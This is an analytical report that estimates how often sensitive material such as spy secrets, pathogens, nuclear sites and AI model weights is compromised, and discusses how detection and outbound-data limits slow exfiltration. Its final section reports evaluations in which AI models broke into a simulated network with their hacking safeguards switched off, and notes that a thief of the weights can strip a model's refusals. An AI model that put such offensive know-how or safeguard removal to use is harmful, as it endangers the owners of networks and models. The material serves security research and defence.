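The spies in the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed little more than their memories and some notes. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the plutonium bomb and described its design to a Soviet courier. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, volunteered similar information. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

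The project's managers kept most workers ignorant of what they were making, but the Los Alamos scientists discussed the bomb freely among themselves because they had to solve its problems together. Limiting what each worker knew therefore could not prevent leaks by people who needed the secret to do their jobs.

At least five people with access to the Manhattan Project's sites are known to have spied for the Soviet Union. If the project employed an average of 100,000 people for three years, that is about 17 spies per million person-years, or 40 times the rate in PERSEREC's figures. The comparison isn't fair, because the project is famous partly for its spies. But a capable state badly wanted to penetrate it, and an average over millions of ordinary clearance holders is a poor guide to the rate at such a target.

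Computers have increased the amount of classified material one person can take. Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo had to photocopy the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and move the volumes by hand. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had copied many of them onto discs. In PERSEREC's data, electronic files made up 3% of the known ways spies prepared material before 1980 and 28% after 1990.

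Snowden worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii and had earlier been a systems administrator, a role that allows someone to move files without needing to read them for work. His administrator's privileges had in effect replaced need-to-know, and he used automated tools to collect documents far outside his duties. The House intelligence committee's review put the number he removed at 1.5 million, though he probably gave journalists many fewer.

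In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied backups of the systems on which the agency built its hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing the material, under the name Vault 7, in March 2017. The CIA's review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 200 times the lower one because the system had no monitoring that could show what had been taken.

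The review attributed the theft to ordinary security failures. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, and the review acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them, the agency might still not have known.

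Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman, maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job required a Top Secret clearance but gave him no reason to read reports on the war in Ukraine. He typed out some of these reports, later photographed printouts, and posted hundreds of pages in a chat group on Discord. They stayed there for months before spreading more widely in April 2023. Supervisors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

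Teixeira wanted to impress his friends and received no money. Herbig found that a desire for recognition rose from 2% of all recorded motives among people who began before 1980 to 13% among those who began after 1990.

The most recent case involves a private company. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops tools for breaking into computers and phones (The Record, *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*). Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools, which the company was meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

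A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in 2026. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, puts the price of the tools at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and quotes the prosecutor as saying that they would have given Russia access to millions of devices.

Williams would be missing from both of the main American counts. He is Australian, and PERSEREC lists only American citizens. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) reports that his lawyers said the tools were not classified, so the theft might never have led to a leak referral. Yet his case is closer to a theft of model weights than most of the espionage on PERSEREC's list, because he was a trusted manager who sold a private company's dangerous software to a hostile state.

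### Outsiders, and a theft nobody has explained

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles records for US government staff, announced that intruders had stolen background investigation files on 21.5 million people. The files recorded applicants' debts, drug use, foreign contacts and relatives. US officials attributed the theft to China. The intruders used a contractor's login, but nobody has shown that the contractor's staff knowingly helped them, so the cause was external.

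Those files were sensitive, but they were on an unclassified network. The material that the SolarWinds intruders are known to have taken, much of it email, also came from unclassified networks. US officials reported no evidence that the intruders had reached classified networks, although they had broken into several departments.

Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, which makes them much harder for a distant attacker to reach. In 2008, however, malicious software from an infected USB stick spread onto classified US military networks, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. Few such cases are publicly known. An insider like Schulte already has access to the network, which may be why insiders account for most known thefts of classified material. Another possible explanation is that outsiders who get in are better at staying hidden.

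In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. It is uncertain how they got out. In 2017, other attackers built one of the tools into WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks that disabled computers around the world.

The tools could have got out of the NSA in at least three ways. First, someone may have broken into an outside server where an operator had left them. Second, an insider may have handed them over. The FBI had arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files, but prosecutors never accused him of giving the files to anyone. Third, an outsider may have stolen the tools from an employee's home computer, since another NSA worker, Nghia Pho, had also taken classified material home.

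The theft counts as external if the tools were taken from the server or the home computer, and as an insider theft only if someone knowingly handed them over. There have been so few thefts on this scale that moving this one out of the "unknown" category could change the apparent balance between insiders and outsiders.

### Mistakes

In February 2022 a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to the UK because they had worked with British forces. The official thought it covered about 150 people, but it also contained hidden data on nearly 19,000 applicants, whom the Taliban might have wanted to find. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025.

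In March 2025 Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser, accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Senior officials then discussed upcoming air strikes on Yemen there, including their timing. The administration denied that the messages were classified. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the defence secretary had sent details from a document marked Secret, although he had the authority to declassify them.

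The officials' use of Signal was a deliberate lapse, but they included a journalist by accident, so the compromise has an accidental cause. It exposed one operation, whereas the British email exposed a whole database because the database was attached to the file the official was sending. The difference did not depend on how careless each sender was.

### How often one event exposed a whole collection

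The deliberate cases differ in the same way. Manning, Snowden and Schulte could each reach a large store of files from one account, and each copied far more than any task required. Williams and Teixeira took selected items over months or years. In the table, an event counts as exposing a whole collection if a single operation released most or a very large part of a database or archive.

Six of the 12 events meet that description, but 50% is certainly too high for thefts of secrets in general, because it is mainly large losses that become famous. The split between causes is no more reliable, because each row has so few events.

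| Cause | Exposed a whole collection | Exposed less, or an unknown amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Manning, 2010; Snowden, 2013; Vault 7, 2016 | Manhattan Project spies, 1940s; Teixeira, 2022–2023; Williams, 2022–2025 | 3 of 6 |
| External | US personnel records, announced in 2015 | Malware on US military networks, 2008; SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | 1 of 3 |
| Accidental | UK Afghan data, 2022 | Signal chat, 2025 | 1 of 2 |
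| Unknown | Shadow Brokers, 2016–2017 | None | 1 of 1 |

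## Estimating the breaches that incident records miss

A register includes a breach only if somebody notices it and then reports it. If people notice half of all breaches and report half of those, the register contains a quarter of the total, and the true rate is four times the rate calculated from it. An analyst can try to estimate both shares, but the share noticed is much harder to estimate than the share reported.

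### Years between betrayal and arrest

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for about 21 years, from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He was two months from mandatory retirement when he was arrested. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for Moscow in 1985 and was arrested about nine years later, in 1994. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked for Cuba for about 17 years, from about 1984 until her arrest in 2001.

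These spies are famous partly because they lasted so long, so their delays are probably not typical. Authorities caught about a quarter of the people on PERSEREC's list before they had passed on anything. The delay also depends on the date the analyst counts from. ClearanceJobs divides Hanssen's spying into three periods: 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. Counting from the start of the last period gives a delay of about two years. To correct a count of new spies, the analyst should count from the first betrayal, because a complete list would include Hanssen from that date.

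If older cases show what share of spies investigators usually catch within a given time, the analyst can correct the low counts for recent years by dividing by that share:

estimated number who began = number known so far / share normally caught by now

Insurers make a similar adjustment for accidents that customers have not yet reported. In the invented example below, ten people began spying in each five-year period.

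| Began spying | Known so far | Share normally caught by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 years ago | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 10–15 years ago | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 5–10 years ago | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| In the last 5 years | 3 | 30% | 10 |

The corrected counts show no change in spying, although the uncorrected counts fall by two-thirds. The correction raises the total from 26 to 40. It adds most to the latest period, where it is least reliable. The usual 95% interval for that period's count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which becomes 2 to 29 after dividing by 30%.

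The shares are difficult to estimate. Every known spy who began in the last five years was caught within five years, because the slower cases haven't come out yet. The analyst therefore has to use older cases and assume that investigators are still about as quick as they were. Even then, the data leave out spies who are never caught, so the corrected figure will still tend to be too low.

PERSEREC's list gave a rate of 0.4 known new spies per million cleared people per year. If 60% of the spies who began between 1990 and 2015 had been discovered by 2017, the true rate would be about 0.7. If only 10% are ever discovered, it would be about 4, and the chance of at least one spy among 500 people over five years would be 1%, rather than the 0.1% implied by the known rate. The 60% and 10% are guesses. Undetected spying could explain the 5,000-fold gap between the known rate and Nevo's example only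 if investigators missed about 4,999 of every 5,000 spies.

Dividing the number of recorded breaches by the detection rate doesn't help when that number is zero. The analyst should instead multiply the exposure by the detection rate. The 2,200 entity-years without a confirmed theft at American select-agent laboratories gave an upper bound of 0.14% a year. If investigators would recognise only half of all thefts, those years count as 1,100 and the bound rises to 0.27%. If they would recognise one theft in ten, the bound rises to 1.4%.

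### Why a copied file is easier to miss

Inventories can reveal that an object has been stolen, but not that a file has been copied, which leaves the original in place. A stolen object stays missing, so each inventory is another chance to notice. If a yearly inventory has a 50% chance of revealing that a vial is missing, five inventories have a 97% chance.

To discover the theft, the owner of a copied file has to catch the thief in the act, find traces in the logs or see somebody use the material, as the CIA did with Vault 7. Logs help only if the system recorded the copying and somebody looks before the records expire. If the thief keeps the material private, the chance of discovery may therefore fall over time, whereas the chance of noticing a missing vial keeps growing.

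Infections can also go unnoticed, and some laboratories look for them by testing their workers' blood. Klotz's *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) describes three workers whose tests in 2006 showed high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. None had symptoms or could recall an accident. The university didn't believe they had caught it in the laboratory, but it had not investigated thoroughly, and Klotz thinks it very unlikely that all three caught it elsewhere. Routine tests can find such cases because they don't depend on anyone noticing an accident. Regular searches of access logs might similarly find unauthorized access to files that no one had noticed.

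The number of known breaches also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. In 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded 64 security findings at nuclear power plants and fuel facilities, 48% fewer than in 2024. Inspections fell by only 10%, from 180 to 162. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity, and part to a change in how the agency inspects. From June 2025, inspectors generally checked only the minimum number of samples each procedure required. Security may have improved, but lighter inspections would also have produced fewer findings.

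### When somebody notices but the register doesn't show it

Manheim and Lewis write that laboratories may keep accidents quiet because workers may expect blame even if they followed every rule, laboratories can lose funding, and governments worry about their reputations.

A register can also miss events without anyone hiding them. The US select-agent program counted ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, but its reporting forms had not required laboratories to identify such incidents. Klotz cites a GAO review that found another 11. The program had therefore counted at most 48% of the incidents, and perhaps a much smaller share, since GAO may have missed some too.

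Underreporting can also distort the apparent causes. Klotz argues that it shouldn't much affect the share of incidents due to human error, because it reduces the number of errors and the total by the same factor. That is true only if workers report their own mistakes as readily as other incidents. If workers had reported only half of their mistakes but all the other incidents, the true share would be 80%, rather than the 67% that Klotz found in the NIH data.

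An anonymous survey can more directly estimate the share of incidents that workers report. If 200 workers recalled 50 incidents and said they had reported 20, the share would be 40%. Some workers will have forgotten minor incidents, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to answer. But anonymity removes some of the fear of blame.

### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

If two people separately compile lists of the same kind of event, the overlap gives some idea of how many events both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

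Let N be the true number of events, n1 and n2 the number on each list, and m the number on both. If the lists are independent, the first should contain about the same share of the second list's events as it does of all events:

m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, take lists of 40 and 30 events with ten in common. The first contains a third of the events on the second, so it probably contains about a third of all events:

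N = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The two lists name 60 different events between them, and an estimated 60 more appear on neither. The estimated total of 120 is rough, with an approximate 95% interval of 70 to 160. It also depends on matching the entries correctly. If the analyst recognised only five of the ten shared events, she would estimate a total of 240.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because serious accidents tend to end up on both lists. If there are 40 serious accidents and 160 minor ones, and two researchers each find 80% of the serious ones and 5% of the minor ones, each will have a list of 40, with about 26 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 62, less than a third of the true 200. If the second researcher had instead avoided accidents already on the first list, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

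Manheim and Lewis report that a 2019 review of papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, contained only three of their 71 events. This suggests that the medical literature misses most such events, but the three can't simply go into the formula. It also needs the total number of events in the review that meet Manheim and Lewis's criteria. If there were only those three, the formula would give

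N = 71 × 3 / 3 = 71

That would mean their list was complete, which Manheim and Lewis think is very unlikely. The formula fails because they built their list partly from earlier reviews. If a researcher copies every suitable event from an earlier list, the overlap is complete however many events both lists have missed. Manheim and Lewis may well have taken one of the three events, a laboratory worker's cowpox infection, from the 2019 review, since none of the other lists they consulted included it. Medical papers are also unlikely to cover missing vials or accidents in secret weapons programmes, so many of the 71 events had little chance of appearing in the review.

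A more promising pair of lists covers American laboratories from 2003 to 2006. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, obtained laboratory records through freedom-of-information requests, while the government compiled reports to Congress. Manheim and Lewis found that the government's reports omitted many of the events in the Sunshine Project's records. But the government's reports often don't give the date or place of an incident, so an analyst would struggle to match entries between the two lists. The analyst would also have to remove events that only one list was meant to cover.

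Comparing overlapping lists can't account for breaches that nobody noticed, since neither list could include them, so the analyst has to correct for those separately. If the analyst estimates from the lists that 120 breaches were noticed, and people notice 60% of breaches, the total is 200. For thefts of files, the correction for unnoticed breaches may be much larger than the correction for noticed breaches missing from both lists, and there is less evidence for it.

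### Staged attacks on nuclear plants

A site may have a clean record only because nobody has tried to rob it. A staged attack measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the analyst must also estimate how often attempts happen.

The NRC has tested the guards at American nuclear power plants in this way since 1991. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), each plant once had an inspection every eight years and now has one every three. In 2025, these "force-on-force" inspections had two phases. Inspectors first toured the site, received briefings and used a model of the plant to discuss possible attacks. Then, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios to probe the plant's likely weaknesses.

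In the second phase, a mock attack force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. A second guard force tried to stop them while the plant's normal guards stayed on duty. Electronic equipment simulated the weapons and explosives.

The NRC completed 33 exercises in 2025 and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the loss of a full set of critical equipment, but the attackers "destroy" part of it first. In an ineffective exercise, the plant fails to show that it can carry out its protective strategy. If the two ineffective exercises are counted as successful attacks, the attackers' success rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 20%. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, so if 2025 had a typical number of exercises, the longer-term rate is about 3%.

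All eight failures led only to "Green" findings, which the NRC defines as having very low security significance. An analyst who counted only findings above Green would miss all of them.

Earlier tests had much worse results. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and guards at 27 of them (47%) had failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, adds that owners had strengthened their security before the tests. Some of the gap arises because the older figure is the share of plants that failed, while the newer one is the share of exercises. With two exercises per plant and a 6% failure rate in each, about 12% of plants would fail at least once. The rest of the gap could come from better security or easier tests.

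The US Energy Department staged similar attacks at its nuclear weapons sites, and critics and officials disagreed about how well the guards did. In 2004 the department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12 had seen simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 exercise, so a good result there may show only that they knew what to expect.

The NRC's results may soon be harder to use. NRC staff argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that simulations and time-outs can skew an exercise and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset. They proposed dropping the labels, which would end the formal results in the annual report to Congress. They also planned to limit how complex a scenario can be, using a scoring system modelled on the Energy Department's, and to stop staging some tactics that are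 hard to simulate fairly.

The changes remove much of the evidence useful for estimating the chance of a successful attack. The staff's case for them is reasonable if the purpose is to help plants fix weaknesses, since owners have less reason to argue about a scenario when the exercise isn't scored. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved a new way of describing results and let plants help write the scenarios. They kept the number of NRC-run exercises at one per inspection, although the staff had wanted two. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe exercises that the plants run themselves. At 18 exercises a year, a failure rate of up to 15% would be plausible even after a year with no failures.

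### The Pentagon's cyber tests

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges whether new military systems can survive the threats they would face in combat. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The shortfalls were mainly in cybersecurity. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable. The rise to 50% is weak evidence of improvement, because if the underlying rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would be rated survivable about one time in eight.

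| Test | Number tested | Share that fell short | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC tests up to 1998 | 57 plants | 47% | 34–61% |
| NRC exercises, 2025 | 33 exercises | 6% | 1–20% |
| Pentagon systems, fiscal 2016–2024 | 132 systems | 70% | 61–77% |
| Pentagon systems, fiscal 2025 | 12 systems | 50% | 21–79% |

The Pentagon's figures can't be used as a theft rate. A system may fail because an attacker could disrupt it, even if nobody could copy its data. The ratings also cover threats other than hacking, and the table counts partly survivable systems as falling short.

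DOT&E also has "red teams" of authorised hackers attack military networks during exercises, as an enemy would. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers nine military commands and four services in fiscal 2023. The outer defences worked at most of them, but red teams that got inside generally achieved their aims. Several commands had become better at stopping the red teams. An analyst can conclude that getting past the outer defences was often the hardest part, but can't estimate the probability of doing so, because the public summary doesn't give the number of attempts or successes.

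The tests also leave out some important systems. In 2023 the office had too little access to commercial clouds to test independently how well they protected classified military data. Some nuclear command networks lacked the capacity to support tests and normal operations at the same time. Staff shortages may widen these gaps. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's finding that cuts since May 2025 limit how widely and deeply the test office can oversee weapons programmes.

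### Advance notice against inside knowledge

Some features of a staged attack help the defenders. A nuclear plant has to arrange a second guard force, so it knows about the exercise in advance, and its guards are likely to be more alert than on an ordinary night. Safety rules also restrict the attackers. In the Pentagon's tests, some networks and subsystems are off limits. A time-out during a nuclear exercise could help either side, though.

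The attackers' inside knowledge, by contrast, may make the 6% too high for outsiders working alone. The NRC's scenarios draw on site tours, briefings, security procedures and earlier inspection reports, which a real outsider would have to steal or do without. The figure may be closer to the truth for outsiders with an insider's help. It is a poor guide to the risk of an employee quietly taking material, because the exercises simulate an armed assault. Only one of the 18 inspections in 2025 was at a fuel facility that has to guard against theft as well as sabotage.

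Nobody has measured how large these effects are. If notice and safety rules cut the attackers' chance of success to a third while inside knowledge doubled it, the true rate would be 9% rather than 6%. If notice and safety rules only halved it while inside knowledge tripled it, the true rate would be 4%. Both figures are well within the 1% to 20% interval that results from having only 33 exercises, so for nuclear plants the small sample may matter as much as the bias.

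The tests probably make defences against state cyberattacks look better than they are. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* warned in fiscal 2019 of a widening gap between the skills of red teams and hostile states. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E still lacked the people and resources to imitate such attackers fully, and by 2023 the red teams had lost many of their experienced members.

Real attackers also have more time than a typical exercise allows, which is one or two weeks. DOT&E therefore gives some teams much longer on a network to look for weaknesses and pass the access they gain to the exercise team. It considers a persistent attacker "highly likely" to get through any outer defence eventually. Ten independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. If all ten face the same barrier, though, the overall chance could stay close to 6%.

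## Adjusting the rates for how weights differ

The rates for laboratories, nuclear sites and secret agencies apply to AI companies only as far as weights resemble what those places guard. An analyst can raise or lower a rate to account for a feature of weights, but only if the original field lacks that feature. For example, a thief can copy weights without removing them. A rate of uranium theft needs adjusting for this, but a rate of spying does not, because spies can copy secret documents in the same way.

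| Feature of weights | Fields that share it | Effect on the rate of compromise | Causes most affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy leaves the original in place | Documents; pathogens in part | Raises it | Insider, external | Good that thefts are harder to notice, poor on how many go unnoticed |
| In constant use on networked machines | None fully | Raises it | External, accidental | Fair |
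| One copy is a total loss | Pathogens | Raises the harm from each theft, not the number of thefts | All | Good |
| Their value draws states | Fissile material, the most important secrets | Raises it | Insider, external | Fair, but mostly from one wartime case |
| Companies lack a state's vetting and counter-intelligence | None | Raises it | Insider | Poor |
| The files are very large | None | Lowers it | External, accidental | Good, if the company limits outgoing data |
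| Nobody can memorise them | Pathogens, fissile material | Lowers it | Insider | Good, but the effect is probably small |
| Running them takes scarce hardware | Fissile material in part | Lowers it | External, mainly criminals | Poor |
| Their value falls as newer models appear | Some documents | Lowers it slightly | Insider, external | Poor |

### Why weights may be easier or more tempting to steal

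Copying mainly increases the number of thefts that nobody notices. An analyst who has already corrected a rate for unnoticed thefts shouldn't raise it again for the same reason. Copying may also increase the total number of thefts, because people are less deterred when they don't expect to be caught, but none of the records shows by how much.

Constant use matters most for attacks from outside. A pathogen can stay in a freezer and a secret file on a separate network, but a model that serves customers has to handle outside requests all day. A company's network is more like the unclassified ones that the SolarWinds intruders and the thieves of US personnel records broke into, so the small number of known thefts from classified networks probably understates the risk to model weights. It is hard to say by how much, since nobody has counted the unclassified networks that faced similar attackers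 and kept them out.

A leaked document usually reveals a small part of what an agency knows, whereas a full copy of the weights gives away the whole model. Stealing weights is harder in one way, because 60% of a weight file is probably useless, while 60% of an archive is still useful. The rates for leaks to the press, 9 to 17 per million person-years, include disclosures of a single document, so they may be too high for thefts that require the whole file.

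States have good reasons to want the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. The best guide to how much such motives raise the rate of spying is the Manhattan Project, where the rate of known spies was about 40 times the modern American rate. But this is a single case, so 40 is better used as the top of a range than as the middle.

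AI companies also can't investigate their staff the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, but accept that private vetting is inherently limited. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the standard, said in *Security* that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

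The effect of weaker vetting is hard to estimate because the spy rate covers only people who passed the government's checks, and there is no unvetted group for comparison. The effect of weaker counter-intelligence can be roughly estimated from PERSEREC's list of 209 American spies. Authorities intercepted 54 of them before they had passed anything on. Without those interceptions, 209 might have succeeded instead of 155, an increase of 35%. The true effect may be larger, because this estimate leaves out people who were deterred by the fear of a sting.

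### How file size slows a thief

A thief could transfer a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) in about 2 hours 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days.

A company can force a thief to use the slower rate by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which also gives security staff more time to notice the theft. If they have a 5% chance of spotting the transfer each day, they have about a 0.5% chance of catching the fast transfer before it finishes and a 99% chance of catching the slow one.

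The SolarWinds attackers had undetected access for 14 months, which would have been long enough to move 4.6 terabytes at 1 megabit per second. A thief might also shrink the file by rounding each weight to fewer digits, a standard way to make models cheaper to run. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the transfer time from 93 days to 23, though the model would probably lose some quality.

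The limit also has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. Suppose a public service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. A connection that can carry this output could carry the whole terabyte in under three days. If only the company's researchers use the model and need a thousandth of that output, the theft would take almost eight years. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

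A large file size does little to stop an employee who can plug in a drive. The CIA's upper estimate for the Vault 7 theft was 34 terabytes, many times the size of the file in this example. Size makes some accidents less likely, since nobody can attach a terabyte to an email as the British official attached the Afghan data, but someone could still leave a storage server open to the internet.

### Memory, hardware and age

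An insider cannot memorize a trillion numbers the way Klaus Fuchs could remember a bomb design, so stealing weights requires copying them with a machine, which may leave a record. This probably has little effect on the insider rate, because the largest modern thefts of secrets, by Manning, Snowden and Schulte, all involved copying files too.

The need for specialised chips to run a model should put off some criminals, but it won't stop a state with its own data centres. A thief may not need to run the model, either. An insider could sell the weights, as Peter Williams sold his employer's hacking tools to a broker, and a criminal gang could demand a ransom for them.

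The value of weights falls as other developers catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power, and might prefer doing that, or training on the model's outputs, to stealing the weights. But a company that keeps training new models always has newer weights worth stealing, so the rate of attempts won't necessarily fall.

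Delaying a theft is more useful because model weights lose value as they age. Limiting outbound data to about 130 kilobits per second would make a one-terabyte file take two years to steal, by which time the model might be worth little to a commercial competitor.

### Combining the adjustments

Giving each of the nine features a multiplier and applying them all would make the estimate look much more precise than it is. If each multiplier is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of eight.

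A range for each cause reflects the uncertainty better. For insiders, multiplying the spy rate for cleared Americans by anything from 1 to 40 seems defensible, before correcting for undetected spies. The lower end applies if the difficulty of taking the whole file cancels out the weaker vetting and the greater interest from states. For accidents, size and networking have opposite effects on the rate, and records from other fields can't show which effect is larger. For outsiders, there is no good rate to multiply because the number of attempts on classified networks is secret, so an analyst has to estimate the number of attempts and their chance of success separately.

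### Research ideas are harder to guard than weights

The techniques behind a model lack most of the protections that weights have. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are also in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these techniques "algorithmic insights" and find them harder to protect for this reason. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights. The experts rated the ways that rely on people, such as getting an employee to talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

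Some of the most valuable ideas are very short, so their size gives them little protection. Participants in the study thought that the attention mechanism, the central idea in most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A stolen idea can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. But some ideas are worth protecting for only a few weeks, because another company soon finds them independently.

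The rates for spies and leakers therefore fit the theft of research ideas better than the theft of weights. An estimate of the chance that a rival catches up through theft of any kind should be higher than one for theft of weights alone. The two risks overlap, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

Protecting ideas at the highest level would also be more intrusive than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on belonging to more than one of the most sensitive research groups. A company might reasonably choose stronger protection for its weights than for its ideas, because weights are easier to defend.

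### AI models as attackers and defenders

Most of the record of outside attacks dates from before AI models could break into a well-defended network by themselves. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had done so in a simulation. The simulated network, Zero Energy, was AISI's hardest test of this kind. It had no planted way in, unlike an easier network that a model had first beaten in April (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

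Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
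|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None succeeded | None succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

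Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% against this network under these conditions. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. To steal weights, an intruder would also have to get a huge file out after breaking in.

The low cost may matter more than the perfect score. RAND put the cost of an operation by a professional hacker at up to $10,000, which would pay for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The hacker would first need a model that will help. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who steals the weights can remove such refusals, so one theft could make the next one easier.

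Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, which suggests the best-protected targets were still beyond them.

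Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a more alarming report at a hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA).

There are good reasons not to take the quotation literally. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that, according to an unnamed US official, Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the government's own testers had used Mythos to probe the networks.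 Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, said it would be a mistake to read it literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

Warner's account is weak evidence about how often an outsider could steal classified files, because the testers worked for the networks' owner, while an outsider would first have to reach a network that is separate from the internet. The account is more relevant to an attacker who already has access to the network or an insider's help.

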